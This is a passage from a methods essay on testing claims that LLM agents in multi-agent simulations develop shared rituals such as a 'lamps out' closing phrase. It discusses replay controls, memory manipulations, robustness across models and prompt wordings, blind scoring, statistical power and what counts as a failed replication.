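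Another check is whether the ritual appears before agents could have copied it from one another. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, a rule changed how much agents contributed in the first period, before they had seen what their partners did, so the change couldn't have spread from agent to agent. Likewise, if most agents write "lamps out" on the first evening before reading anyone else's message, contact didn't spread the phrase.

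### A partner that cannot respond

If contact matters, the cause could be what the other agents write or that they respond. A *replay control* separates these explanations. The researcher records the chat in one run and feeds the messages, at their original times, to an agent in another run. That agent reads what the other agents wrote, but they cannot respond to its posts.

Psychologists have long used this method with infants. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* describes an experiment in which four two-month-olds and their mothers saw each other over closed-circuit television. The infants looked less at replays of their mothers than at the live picture. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes replay as a stricter test of whether infants expect a response than the older method of asking the mother to keep a blank face. *Deflecting the Value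 Compass* (2026) reports a related control with adults. Some participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot, while others read a fixed AI-written text about it in the same interface.

For the ritual, the researcher would replay chats from worlds where "lamps out" caught on. If agents reading the recordings adopt the phrase as often as agents in live worlds, reading the text is enough. If they adopt it much less often, other agents' responses matter, perhaps because they thank or imitate an agent that uses the phrase. Recordings from worlds without the ritual would show how often agents start using the phrase without seeing it. Each agent should get a different recording, because 50 agents that read the same one are not 50 separate tests.

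A weakness of replays is that an agent may ask a question the recording doesn't answer, then behave differently because everyone seems to ignore it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which covers the replay of agents' tool calls, recommends an explicit rule for requests that don't match the recording. Here, the researcher could leave such questions unanswered, count them, and check whether agents with many unanswered questions drop the ritual more often.

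Two identical replays can also turn out differently. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replayed saved days from 30 games in which players have hidden roles, and changed how one player spoke. The model could give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers therefore ran replays with no changes and measured noise by the differences between them. They also reused the stored replies up to the player's first altered speech, so that the two versions couldn't differ before then.

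### Changing the memory, the model and the wording

Once some worlds have the ritual, researchers can use memory snapshots to find out what maintains it. They would make copies of an agent in four versions:

- with its own notes
- with no notes
- with the notes of an agent from a world without the ritual
- with neutral text as long as its own notes, to control for length

Researchers would then put some copies into a replica of the old group and others into a new group that has never seen the ritual. If copies without notes soon resume the ritual in the old group, either the chat or the other agents are maintaining it. If copies with their own notes bring the ritual into the new group and copies without notes don't, the notes can carry it.

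Researchers should also repeat the whole experiment with several models and several wordings of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave both agents the same strategic persona, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list, and ran 30 games with each version. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The format changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

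Some rewordings even reverse an effect. Liu and colleagues wrote several versions of a rule about disliking unequal outcomes, all intended to mean the same thing, and found that different versions could move cooperation in opposite directions. If "lamps out" appears only with one wording of the instructions, it is a property of that wording.

### Human input and blind scoring

Researchers should log everything that people do to the agents, including messages, file edits and changes to the harness, with the time of each. Outsiders studying Moltbook had no such log and had to guess at human involvement from the timing of posts. Even small interventions can affect what the agents do. If a staff member writes "what a lovely tradition" on the third evening, the agents may continue it for that person's benefit, and the later evenings no longer show what they would have done alone.

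Scorers shouldn't know which condition each log came from. Full logs would reveal this, because nobody replies to an agent that works alone. The researcher can give scorers only each agent's last message of the day, with names and dates removed and the messages from all conditions shuffled together. Scorers group the messages that share a closing phrase, and the researcher then restores the dates and applies the definition. A language model can do most of this work, but people should check a sample, because automated judges can raise many false alarms, as one did with the email agents.

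### How many worlds?

We can infer very little from a single world with the ritual about how often it occurs. Let $p$ be the share of worlds that would develop it. An exact 95 per cent interval excludes any value of $p$ that gives a probability below 2.5 per cent to a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the one observed. One world develops the ritual with probability $p$, so seeing it in one world out of one excludes only values below 2.5 per cent, and the interval runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Seeing it in ten worlds out of ten would narrow the interval to between 69 and 100 per cent.

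Now suppose that the ritual appears in seven of ten worlds with memory and contact, and in two of ten control worlds. If the conditions made no difference, the nine worlds with the ritual could be any nine of the 20. There are 167,960 ways to choose them, and 11,720 of these give a split at least as uneven as seven to two. The probability of such a split is therefore

$$\frac{11{,}720}{167{,}960}\approx0.07$$

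This is the two-sided *p*-value from Fisher's exact test. The result is inconclusive by the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the difference between 70 and 20 per cent looks large. Eight worlds against two would give 0.02.

A real difference can easily fail this test. If the true rates are 70 and 20 per cent, an experiment with ten worlds per condition will give a p-value below 0.05 only about 43 per cent of the time. With 20 worlds per condition, that rises to about 85 per cent.

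Very small experiments can't reach the threshold. Zheng and colleagues compared three runs with three in one of their tests. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs in each group, it can be as low as 0.03.

Adding agents to a world doesn't solve the problem, because agents in the same world influence one another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between agents in the same world, then $n$ agents count as

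$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 agents and a correlation of 0.2, this gives $50/10.8$, or about 4.6. Even a million agents would count as no more than five. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 in their groups of eight, and the highest of these reduces eight agents to about four. For comparing two conditions, even 4.6 is too generous if each condition has only one world, because any difference could come from the worlds' separate histories.

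The experiment needs more worlds still to show that memory and contact have a greater effect together than their separate effects would add up to. The quantity to estimate is

$$I=(p_{\text{both}}-p_{\text{memory}})-(p_{\text{contact}}-p_{\text{neither}})$$

Suppose the ritual appears in 70 per cent of worlds with both memory and contact, 20 per cent with memory only, 20 per cent with contact only and 10 per cent with neither. Then $I$ is 40 percentage points. With ten worlds per condition, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is 49 points in either direction, so the experiment couldn't distinguish this result from no combined effect. With 40 worlds per condition, or 160 in all, the margin falls to 24 points.

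### Keeping the cost down

Few teams have the computing power to run 160 large worlds. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs, a powerful type of AI chip, to run the model for their ten worlds of 50 agents. But smaller groups can greatly reduce the number of agents a team needs. With 200 agents and a correlation of 0.2, four worlds of 50 count as about 19 independent agents, while 20 worlds of ten count as about 71. Small groups may behave differently, as they did in the naming game, so the team should still run a few worlds at the original size.

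It also helps to start with the easiest tests. Reading the agents' instructions takes almost no effort, and running a few hundred single sessions takes little. If the phrase appears in either, the team may not need to run the large worlds.

Strong effects also need fewer runs to detect than weak ones. Liu and colleagues tested five rules in a cooperation game, using 268 combinations of model and wording, then drew smaller samples from these. Samples of eight combinations were always enough to identify the strongest rule. Even with samples of 40, conclusions about the individual rules matched those from the full sample only 80.4 per cent of the time, because some effects were close to zero.

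Ye and colleagues answer the objection about cost by matching the amount of testing to the claim. A report that a ritual appeared once needs only modest checks, a claim that memory and contact caused it needs the controls described here, and a company's plan to change its products because of the finding needs more testing still.

### What counts as a failure to replicate?

Researchers should decide this before the new runs start, along with the smallest difference they would consider important. Ye and colleagues sort results into four classes, called robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive. Applied to the ritual, and with two further outcomes added, the possibilities look like this:

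| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ritual recurs across models and wordings, and more often with memory and contact | Robust, within the conditions tested |
| It recurs only with some models or group sizes | Scope-limited |
| It depends on how the same instructions are worded | Implementation-sensitive |
| The data fit both no difference and an important one | Inconclusive |
| It is just as common without memory or contact | The observation replicates, but the explanation fails |
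| Groups settle on a different phrase each time | A shared closing phrase replicates, but "lamps out" was an accident of one run |

If none of the ten new worlds develops a ritual, the original report may still be accurate. A ritual that arises in 10 per cent of worlds would be absent from all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Ten failures rule out only rates above 31 per cent, so they would refute a claim that agents usually develop such a ritual, but not that they sometimes do.

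A failure to reproduce a pattern is also weak evidence against it if the model has changed since the original experiment. Companies can update a commercial model without changing its name, which is why Alisch and colleagues chose an open one. In Zheng and colleagues' DeepSeek experiments, some runs with conversation used a model listed as "deepseek-chat", the matching runs without conversation used "deepseek-v4-flash", and nobody recorded the exact versions. The difference between those runs could therefore come from the model as well as from the conversation. Alternating between conditions throughout the experiment would have exposed both to any change in the model.

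If a company has retired the original model, researchers can test only its successors. Finding the pattern in a successor is evidence that it is general. If it doesn't appear, the pattern may not extend to newer models, or the first report may have been a fluke, and researchers can't tell which without the original model.
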